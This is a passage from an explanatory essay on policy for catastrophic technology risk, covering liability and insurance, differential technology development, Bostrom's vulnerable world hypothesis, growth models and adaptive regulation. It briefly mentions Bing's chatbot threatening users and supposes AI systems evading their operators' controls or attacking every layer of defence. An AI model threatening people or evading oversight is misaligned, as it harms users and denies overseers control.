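If those cities are typical, the national toll was about 4,600. The accident itself may eventually cause about 130 deaths from radiation, and the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232. The Cato Institute brief concludes that the shutdown probably did more harm than the accident, but policy should compare the shutdown with the future accidents it could prevent, not with one that had already happened. On these figures, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents like Fukushima in four years to save lives overall, which is very unlikely given Japan's record. The economists' conclusion therefore still holds, unless the next accident would have been far worse.

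*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found a second way the shutdown caused deaths. The government urged people to save electricity, many used less air conditioning, and deaths rose, particularly on extremely hot days. The two death tolls can't simply be added, since the same regions may have had both high prices and strict saving targets.

Delayed medicines provide older examples. In the early 1970s, British doctors could prescribe practolol, a beta blocker (a type of heart drug) that American regulators had not approved. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. He had good reason to think beta blockers would help. In a Norwegian trial published in 1981, 152 of 939 heart attack survivors died on a placebo, compared with 98 of 945 on timolol, another beta blocker. The United States approved timolol for this use later that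 year.

But practolol itself damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. American caution delayed a valuable kind of treatment but also kept out a harmful version of it. Some of the delay was due to a lack of convincing trials, which a more permissive regulator could not have supplied. Caution had worked better with thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an American official, kept it off the American market by asking for more evidence.

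These cases show that officials should count the deaths a precaution causes, which are easy to miss because death certificates don't list high electricity prices as a cause. The cases are much weaker evidence about dangers to civilisation, because in each one the worst plausible outcome was limited and researchers could count the victims afterwards. A precaution that causes 4,600 deaths is a bad way to prevent one Fukushima. It would be worth taking if it removed even a 1 in a million chance of human extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But a government that took a thousand such precautions, most of them against threats that were never real, would cause 4.6 million deaths.

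### Liability in place of permission

People who oppose prior approval usually rely on the courts to discourage recklessness. A company may release a product without permission, but it has to pay if the product hurts people. *The Proactionary Principle* favors this approach because the common law, which judges develop case by case, bases liability on how foreseeable the harm was. Wildavsky liked the older law of negligence, but complained that courts had made the law resemble regulation by holding companies liable even when they were not at fault. Short replied that the older law had allowed a good deal of callousness, and that lawsuits had never done much to deter injuries that take years to appear.

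In principle, liability has a great advantage over regulation. A company usually knows more about its product than any official does, and if it expects to pay for all the harm the product causes, it has reason to use that knowledge. It will pay for any safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Liability gives a firm too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion develops a technology with a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the firm can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected payment is $100 million a year. If a safety system costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk, it would save the public $5 billion a year but the firm only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about profit would not buy it. Such a firm would also have no financial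 reason to care whether the disaster did $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) thinks AI companies already behave somewhat like this. They invest too little in safety because they are unlikely to bear the cost of harm that is spread across society and face strong pressure to outpace their competitors. Liability would give a company no financial reason to avoid causing human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

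### Repairs to liability

In the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a severe nuclear accident, and power companies did not want to build reactors that might bankrupt them. In 1957, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of government cover and protected companies from claims above the total.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate, and victims do not depend on one company's assets.

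The $16 billion pool is still small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government expected compensation for Fukushima to cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. If an accident in the United States cost more than the pool held, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. The pool would cover 1.6 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster, and because the Act caps the owners' liability, they have no financial reason to prevent the damage beyond the cap.

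Governments could instead require companies to insure against the whole loss, as the Future of Humanity Institute proposed for dangerous laboratories. In the example above, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, as much as the firm is worth, so the firm would have to make its technology much safer or give it up. This is the right incentive, but the firm would in effect need an insurer's permission to proceed. Even if an insurer could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it would need enough money to cover the loss. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have only about $700 billion of capital in total.

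Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested a way to charge AI companies for disasters too large to insure. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages after near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The aim is to make a company's expected payments equal the harm it would otherwise escape paying for:

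punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × harm) / probability of a near miss

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. If a court awards $10 billion after a near miss, the company's expected payment is also $1 billion (1/10 × $10 billion), and there will still be a court to enforce the award.

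But the award would be 100 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of even ten times the damage would be constitutional. The award could also be too large to pay. If the catastrophe is extinction, valued as before at $80,000 trillion, the award comes to $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. And some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. Weil's proposal could still improve companies' behaviour a good deal where the risk is of a mid-sized disaster, one that would bankrupt a firm but leave the legal system intact.

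### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. They set out their own approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet. Its effects may be enormous but will take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they get much out of a new tool.

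Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the early use of chatbots refutes this, because having users is different from changing an economy. Kolt notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But in a 2024 American survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, and it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Although a person can open an account in a minute, a hospital may need years to decide which diagnoses to trust to a machine.

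If change is gradual, people have time to notice and correct problems, so Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, much as Wildavsky did. They would put many defences outside the AI system. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because the restriction would be difficult to enforce as the cost of building models falls, and because society would depend on those companies, any of which might fail.

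Resilience is a good answer to fraud, where people can recover from any one mistake. It is less convincing for a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, unless defences are ready beforehand. Preparing those defences, by stockpiling vaccines or screening DNA orders, is a form of anticipation. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends heavily on the pace of change. In November 2025, they published an essay with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next few years. A government can watch for signs that this is happening, which makes the disagreement more practical.

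### Whether to wait for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government which demands evidence of harm before passing any AI rules may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. Casper and colleagues were responding to several politicians and researchers who had argued that governments should base AI rules on such evidence, and they agree that evidence is essential.

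In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Liability can make such secrecy worse, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers in case a jury later sees an engineer's worried email. The absence of accidents is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.

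Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Ignorance can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to move faster on process rules that would reduce it. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, having outsiders assess the risks and protecting employees who report violations.

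Some critics worry that these rules would burden developers, and others that they would lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies had already promised to do much of this, and that any stricter rules would be adopted because the evidence had persuaded people. The second answer is persuasive, since people who want policy to follow evidence have little reason to object to rules adopted on that basis. The first is weaker. Registration costs little, but some of the other measures could cost a lot, and a large company can afford a team of outside assessors more easily than a small competitor can.

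They are also suspicious of people who ask for more evidence, noting that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same request to delay regulation for years. They complain, for example, that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and others, did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Readers should know about such ties, but the argument should be judged on its merits. The two camps are also closer on process rules than the tone of the dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and they too wanted a registry and incident reports, though they did not specify what regulators should do to get them. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements.

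They still disagree more about bans and limits. Incident reports might show that AI systems were evading their operators' controls or helping amateurs to handle dangerous viruses, which would be a good reason to tighten the rules. But no reporting system can provide the record of extinctions needed to calculate the risk of one. Casper and colleagues call limited understanding a legitimate but "not necessarily decisive" reason to postpone substantive rules, and they do not say how much evidence would be enough to stop a release.

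## Choosing which technologies come first

Besides permitting or stopping a technology, a government can try to ensure that protection against it arrives first. This approach, called differential technology development, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. For example, hospitals might have a vaccine before anyone knows how to make the virus it works against.

Bostrom proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies are developed in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He doubted that governments could completely ban a technology that promised large profits. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a few violators do little damage, but one breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast technologies developed, and perhaps over their order.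 In biology, he wanted to hasten vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop someone determined. Public opposition also seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, even without an outright ban.

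The order in which people invent technologies can matter even if they eventually invent everything they can. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

### Four kinds of technology

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a scheme for people who fund or regulate research. The scheme sorts technologies into four kinds. The table applies them to a proposal for vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. Such vaccines could cheaply stop diseases before they reached people, but the same methods might help somebody make a contagious weapon.

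| Kind | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | A vaccine that spreads between animals |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less harmful | A weak point built into the vaccine virus |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without changing the risky technology | Faster detection of outbreaks |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | A vaccine that cannot spread |

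A safety technology works only if people use it. A terrorist would leave out the weak point that careful scientists would include for safety. Even governments have trouble getting safeguards used. Sandberg notes that the American armed forces resented the electronic locks ordered for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Outbreak detection, by contrast, works whether the threat comes from terrorists, careless laboratories or nature. A substitute for a self-spreading vaccine also has to compete on cost, since the vaccine's appeal is that nobody has to treat every bat.

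Sandbrink and colleagues present the scheme as one way to find policies, which officials should then judge more broadly. The scheme can still help after a harmful technology has spread, as clean energy has shown. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps its main argument.

### Ways to change the order

Solar power is the best example of governments deliberately speeding up a substitute. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total shipments have doubled. At that rate, ten doublings multiply shipments by about a thousand and cut the price by 89 per cent. Governments that subsidised expensive early panels therefore helped make later ones cheap for everyone.

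Research grants are the most direct tool, because academics tend to work on what gets funded. But grants pay for effort whether or not it succeeds, while prizes pay only for results, so prizes suit problems where the funder can describe success but doesn't know who will achieve it. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest that ended in 2025, with prizes for AI systems that found and repaired software flaws.

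Government procurement helps when a protective product has no ordinary market. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. Governments could make similar promises for protective masks or broad antiviral drugs, which few people buy before a pandemic.

Publication norms can slow a dangerous technology, but they depend on people recognising the danger. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. When scientists do recognise a danger and ask colleagues to keep quiet, few will agree without being told why, but explaining the reason spreads the secret.

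Sandberg compared many attempts to restrict technologies and found none that worked completely. Bans worked best when few people wanted the technology, when it needed large and visible facilities, or when one authority could enforce the rules. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning with little difficulty because hardly anyone wanted it. But in the 1990s, the US government failed to contain strong encryption, which anyone could copy over the internet. Bans can also protect the wrong people, as when Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it.

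Speeding up protective technologies has an advantage over slowing dangerous ones because it doesn't need everyone to agree. Suppose 20 laboratories independently consider publishing a dangerous discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If ten funders independently consider a useful protective project, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 97 per cent.

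Rivalry makes delay even harder. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. The leader may then have time to work on safety, but only while it stays ahead.

### The urn of inventions

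Delaying a dangerous technology does little good if protection against it is never developed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

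In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have closed physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would have found the method. They might have tried to confiscate the materials, but people would have hidden some. Sooner or later, someone would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed. Real nuclear bombs need rare materials, but nobody knew that when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

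The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

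- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
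| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reasons to cause or risk mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people have reasons to do small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than in reality |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people miss | An experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

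An engineered virus that amateurs could make would be a type 1 vulnerability. A race to build advanced AI could be type 2a if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

### Why the draws are not independent

If each new technology drawn from the urn has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being a black ball, the chance of getting at least one in 1,000 draws is about 63 per cent. Taleb and colleagues use the same arithmetic for repeated gambles.

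But some inventions make others less dangerous. Suppose one protective technology, such as very fast vaccine production, cuts the risk of every later draw to 0.01 per cent. If it arrives after 800 draws, the total risk falls only from 63 to 56 per cent. If the same balls leave the urn in a different order and the protective technology arrives after 200 draws, the total falls to 24 per cent.

A single technology can also lead to several dangerous ones. Cheap machines for making DNA, for example, would make several kinds of biological weapon easier to develop, so a government that delayed the machines might delay all of those weapons. Bostrom represents such links as elastic bands between balls in the urn, so that pulling out one ball drags others along. He also gives the balls textures that hint at their colours, since nobody could choose a better order without some way to predict the colours.

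Uncertainty about how many black balls the urn contains also links the draws. Suppose there is an even chance that it contains none and an even chance that 0.2 per cent of its balls are black. Any single draw still has a 0.1 per cent chance of being black, but the chance of drawing at least one black ball in 1,000 draws is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if 0.1 per cent of the balls were known to be black.

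### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe in itself. Differential development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, can buy time, but it cannot solve the problem if attack stays much easier than defence.

Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Some weapons might let one person kill a million people, and others everybody, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could vary by a factor of nearly 10,000. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by about 8 per cent, because it would prevent devastation only by weapons for which there were barely enough attackers before.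 Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves much more effective policing for type 1 vulnerabilities and much stronger global governance for type 2a. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. If each tag cost about $140 a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. An international authority would stop states from using black-ball technologies or refusing to police their own citizens. Such a system might take years to build, but an attack might come with only days or hours of warning, so he doubts governments could safely wait until they needed it.

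The civil-liberties objection is that universal surveillance and a world government would be ideal tools for a tyrant. A regime that monitored every conversation could stop any opposition before it began, and dissidents would have no other country to flee to. A permanent tyranny of this kind could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Accepting a 1 per cent chance of it to avoid a 2 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent of humanity might well be a mistake, because humanity could recover from those deaths.

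Surveillance would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, wants to destroy a city, and the system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter. Officers could clear most of them, but an officer who expects nearly every alarm to be false may also miss a real one.

Bostrom acknowledges many of these dangers, including "turnkey totalitarianism" if a government built the system but kept it switched off. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve its use. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. He says he discusses almost none of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and he concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of both.

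He recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. The case for these is much stronger than the case for universal surveillance, because they address one of the most plausible black balls and affect thousands of specialists rather than billions of people.

### Defensive accelerationism and layers of defence

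Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants protection without that concentration of power. In late 2023, he published "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with optimists that most technology has made people better off, but sees advanced AI as a likely exception. He calls his position "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and differential.

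Buterin objects to both sides of the AI debate because he thinks too many of their plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. He prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air, more secure software and fact-checking by ordinary users. Better air filters protect against both natural and engineered viruses, and a government can't easily turn them against its citizens.

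Decentralised defence has two weaknesses. Clean office air also protects the workers' families and neighbours, which makes it partly a public good, so someone still has to subsidise the filters. Some attacks may also be much cheaper than any defence against them. No household can protect itself against a nuclear bomb, so the world relies on governments to guard uranium and deter one another.

In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. For a pandemic, DNA screening is prevention, rapid vaccine production is response, and a remote shelter with its own food is resilience.

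To cause extinction, a disaster has to get through all three layers:

risk of extinction = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global) × P(it kills everyone)

The second and third probabilities are calculated given that the earlier layers have failed. If the three probabilities are 10, 10 and 1 per cent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so a planner should look for the one that is cheapest to halve, even if that layer already looks strong. But improving one layer can change the probability that the others fail. Screening may stop clumsy attackers while letting through skilled ones, whose viruses are harder to contain. The layers may also help very little against a hostile AI system, which could attack all three at once.

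### Can people tell protection from danger in advance?

Differential development and d/acc both assume that people can identify protective technologies before they know how others will use them. Nielsen doubts this. Even a shield against nuclear missiles, like the one the US government planned in the 1980s, might make a country more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Ordinary safety products can have similar effects. The online post *Thinking Out Loud* notes that large cars protect their occupants partly by shifting the danger to people in smaller cars.

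A vaccine platform is a method that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease by changing one part of the vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna used such a platform to design its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Such speed mainly helps defenders, although an army that had secretly vaccinated itself could release a virus against everyone else.

The danger of a vaccine platform depends on its design. Moderna's vaccine carries genetic instructions that cannot spread from person to person. Other platforms deliver the instructions with modified viruses, which researchers sometimes alter to get past immunity that patients already have. Knowing how to do this could also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Funders will therefore learn more by comparing two designs, which often shows which one is safer, than by asking whether vaccine platforms in general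 are protective.

AI that finds software flaws is harder to classify, because attackers and defenders can use the same tool. Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and once they repair a flaw everywhere, attackers can no longer use it. But repairs take time to reach people. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the update. For this technology, it is most useful to ask who gets it first. A developer could give a new model to the maintainers of important software some months before anyone else, although devices that nobody updates would remain exposed.

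Sandberg thinks prediction is easiest when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be more destructive than ordinary explosives because nuclear reactions release much more energy. The danger of experiments that make viruses more transmissible is similarly obvious. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly.

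Opinions about AI show how unreliable judgements about protective technologies can be. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth hastening, because it could help people defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, although he finds it plausible that AI will prove essential to defence. He recommends reassessing each technology regularly, with judgements from independent sources. This unreliability is also a reason to prefer support that funders can withdraw, and to start with technologies like air filters, whose misuse is hard to imagine.

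### Whether faster progress could be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that developing all technologies faster would often lower the total risk. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous period with a 0.5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year, after which it becomes safe. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent.

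Stopping technological development would be worse than either. If nuclear weapons and other existing technologies carried even a small constant risk, a world that stayed at its current level of technology would eventually suffer a catastrophe. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because the world would probably have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again. The danger of stopping is the main difference from Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction, in which stopping is perfectly safe.

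The simplest version of the model assumes that the risk eventually falls towards zero. A second version gives a reason why it might. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and they choose a fraction x of it, giving up the rest for safety. The annual risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is larger than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people change nothing, the risk doubles. But if they halve x, they consume as much as before and the risk is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², so it falls by half. As in Jones's first model, richer people put more weight on survival, so they choose more safety. If that effect is strong enough, risk first rises and then falls quickly enough to make long-term survival possible.

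The result also requires every technology to speed up together. Suppose the annual risk starts at 1 per cent, dangers grow in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5 after t years, and safety measures developed separately divide the risk by (1 + t)². The total risk over all time is then 0.02, which gives a 98 per cent chance of survival. If faster progress makes the dangers grow as (1 + t)^1.5 while the safety measures keep their old pace, the total risk grows without limit and the chance of survival over all time is zero. Differential development is meant to prevent this kind of imbalance, which could arise in AI if capabilities advance faster but safety research does not.

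The first two versions also assume that danger comes from having a technology, not from developing it. Suppose each of ten experiments carries a 0.1 per cent risk. Doing two a year instead of one brings the danger forward, but the total stays at about 1 per cent. If running two at once is four times as dangerous as running one, the total rises to about 2 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this in a later version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. There may then be a safest speed, beyond which faster growth adds risk. In the 2025 abstract, they say this speed is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

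A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument for faster growth fails if the peak of the risk is very high, as it might be with AI. In the basic model, a high peak does not change the result, because the world has to go through it anyway and going through it faster is safer. But the reader points out that society could lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth, which would be better than only getting through it quickly.

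Competition between countries is a more serious problem for the model, because its planner buys more safety as people grow richer. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* reports an objection from a commenter on an early draft, who argued that states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Growth would then make the weapons more affordable without making anyone more willing to give them up.

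## Regulation that changes as evidence comes in

Nielsen advises people who want to speed up protective technologies to keep reassessing which ones are protective. Adaptive regulation applies the same idea to rules. Officials adopt a provisional rule, require somebody to collect data on its effects, review it on a fixed date and revise it. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define adaptive regulation as a process that lets officials learn and modify policy over time, using data they collect and analyse. Planned adaptive regulation differs from eventually amending a bad law because officials arrange for the data and the review when they write the rule.

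Starting early with a provisional rule may also be politically easier. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies need so much information to justify a rule that they put off writing one until the new industry is strong enough to block it. Examples include fracking and e-cigarettes. A rule due for review can reasonably rest on weaker evidence, because its mistakes need not last as long.

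### The American soot standard

The United States has regulated air quality in this way for decades. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each national standard every five years. The standard for fine particles, or soot, limits their average concentration over a year. Monitors around the country measure the pollution, researchers study its effects on health, and a scientific committee advises the EPA on whether to change the limit. The agency set the limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, lowered it to 12 in 2012 and kept it there in 2020.

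The journalist Steven Jones reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026) that, in the latest review, the committee unanimously found a limit of 12 micrograms inadequate. Most members favoured 8 to 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. Up to this point the cycle had worked, since new evidence had led to a stricter rule.

The process broke down at the next step. Industry groups and several states challenged the standard in court, and in 2025, under a new president, the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule. The agency argued that its previous leaders had exceeded their authority and should have considered the cost to businesses (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). The court unanimously rejected the request in June 2026. In July, another court ordered the EPA to identify the areas that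 violate the standard by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). That deadline is three years after the agency adopted the limit, a year longer than the Act normally allows. Areas that violate the standard will then have about six more years to comply.

The EPA had plenty of evidence throughout, but the standard survived because the law set duties and deadlines that outsiders could ask a court to enforce. This is a reason to be wary of weaker schemes. In *Evidence-First Regulation*, Wegener (2026) proposes attaching a learning plan and scheduled, nonbinding reviews to new rules. Agencies might accept such reviews more readily, but an agency that disliked the findings could ignore them.

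Regulators can also learn from experience with soot fairly easily, because researchers can estimate how many people it kills each year and officials can still tighten a limit that turns out to be too loose.

### Why emerging technologies need more than review

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (Rowell and Wiener, 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. It describes four features that these technologies often share: officials start with little information, the technology keeps changing, its risks or benefits may be extreme, and people may react to the rules.

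Their case for revising rules by default is that officials lack information and the technology keeps changing. A rule based on poor information will probably contain mistakes, which a later review can correct. Even a rule that was right at first may stop fitting the technology, so officials need to review it repeatedly. Someone who defends a fixed rule therefore has to explain why officials would learn nothing useful after adopting it. There are sometimes good reasons to keep a rule fixed anyway, such as a company's need to know the rules before it spends billions on a factory.

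Scheduled reviews help much less with tail risks, because the first observation of one may be the disaster itself. Rowell and Wiener recommend specifying the extreme outcomes and then exploring ways to deal with them, such as scenario planning. For engineered pathogens, officials might specify a virus that spreads as easily as measles and kills a tenth of the people it infects, then work out how hospitals and food suppliers would cope. The aim is to make the event easier to imagine before it happens. Rowell and Wiener include extreme benefits, so officials should also consider whether a rule might block a cure for a common disease.

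A rule that seems sound can fail because of how people react to it. If a government limits the computing power that companies may use to train an AI model, the companies may find ways to get the same abilities with less. Rowell and Wiener call such risks "reactive". They recommend that regulators prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it, because prevention may fail in ways that the rule itself encouraged.

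### Learning while a technology spreads

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will happen at an unknown time, and the damage in each sector using it will be proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

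The important assumption is about irreversible harm. When disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, so they go on suffering the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. A sector should switch only when

G > μ × λ × η × H

where G is the extra output it would gain now, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster arrives if it is, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and H is the future loss from being stuck. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was more productive.

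Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence of safety, so μ falls. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is dangerous, in which case a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage each year would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

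| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should use it, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should use it, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

New technologies are best adopted slowly at first and then faster. A technology whose power grows faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its harms grow along with its power. When most of its benefits lie far in the future, delaying them by a few years loses little of their value.

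These dates are not a timetable for AI, because the inputs are rough guesses and the model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example. The model therefore cannot cover the growth of 10 per cent a year that Jones considered in *The A.I. Dilemma*. It also assumes that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. If they could learn about its dangers only by using it, they would learn nothing while it was kept out of every sector for 15 years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors first might then be worthwhile.

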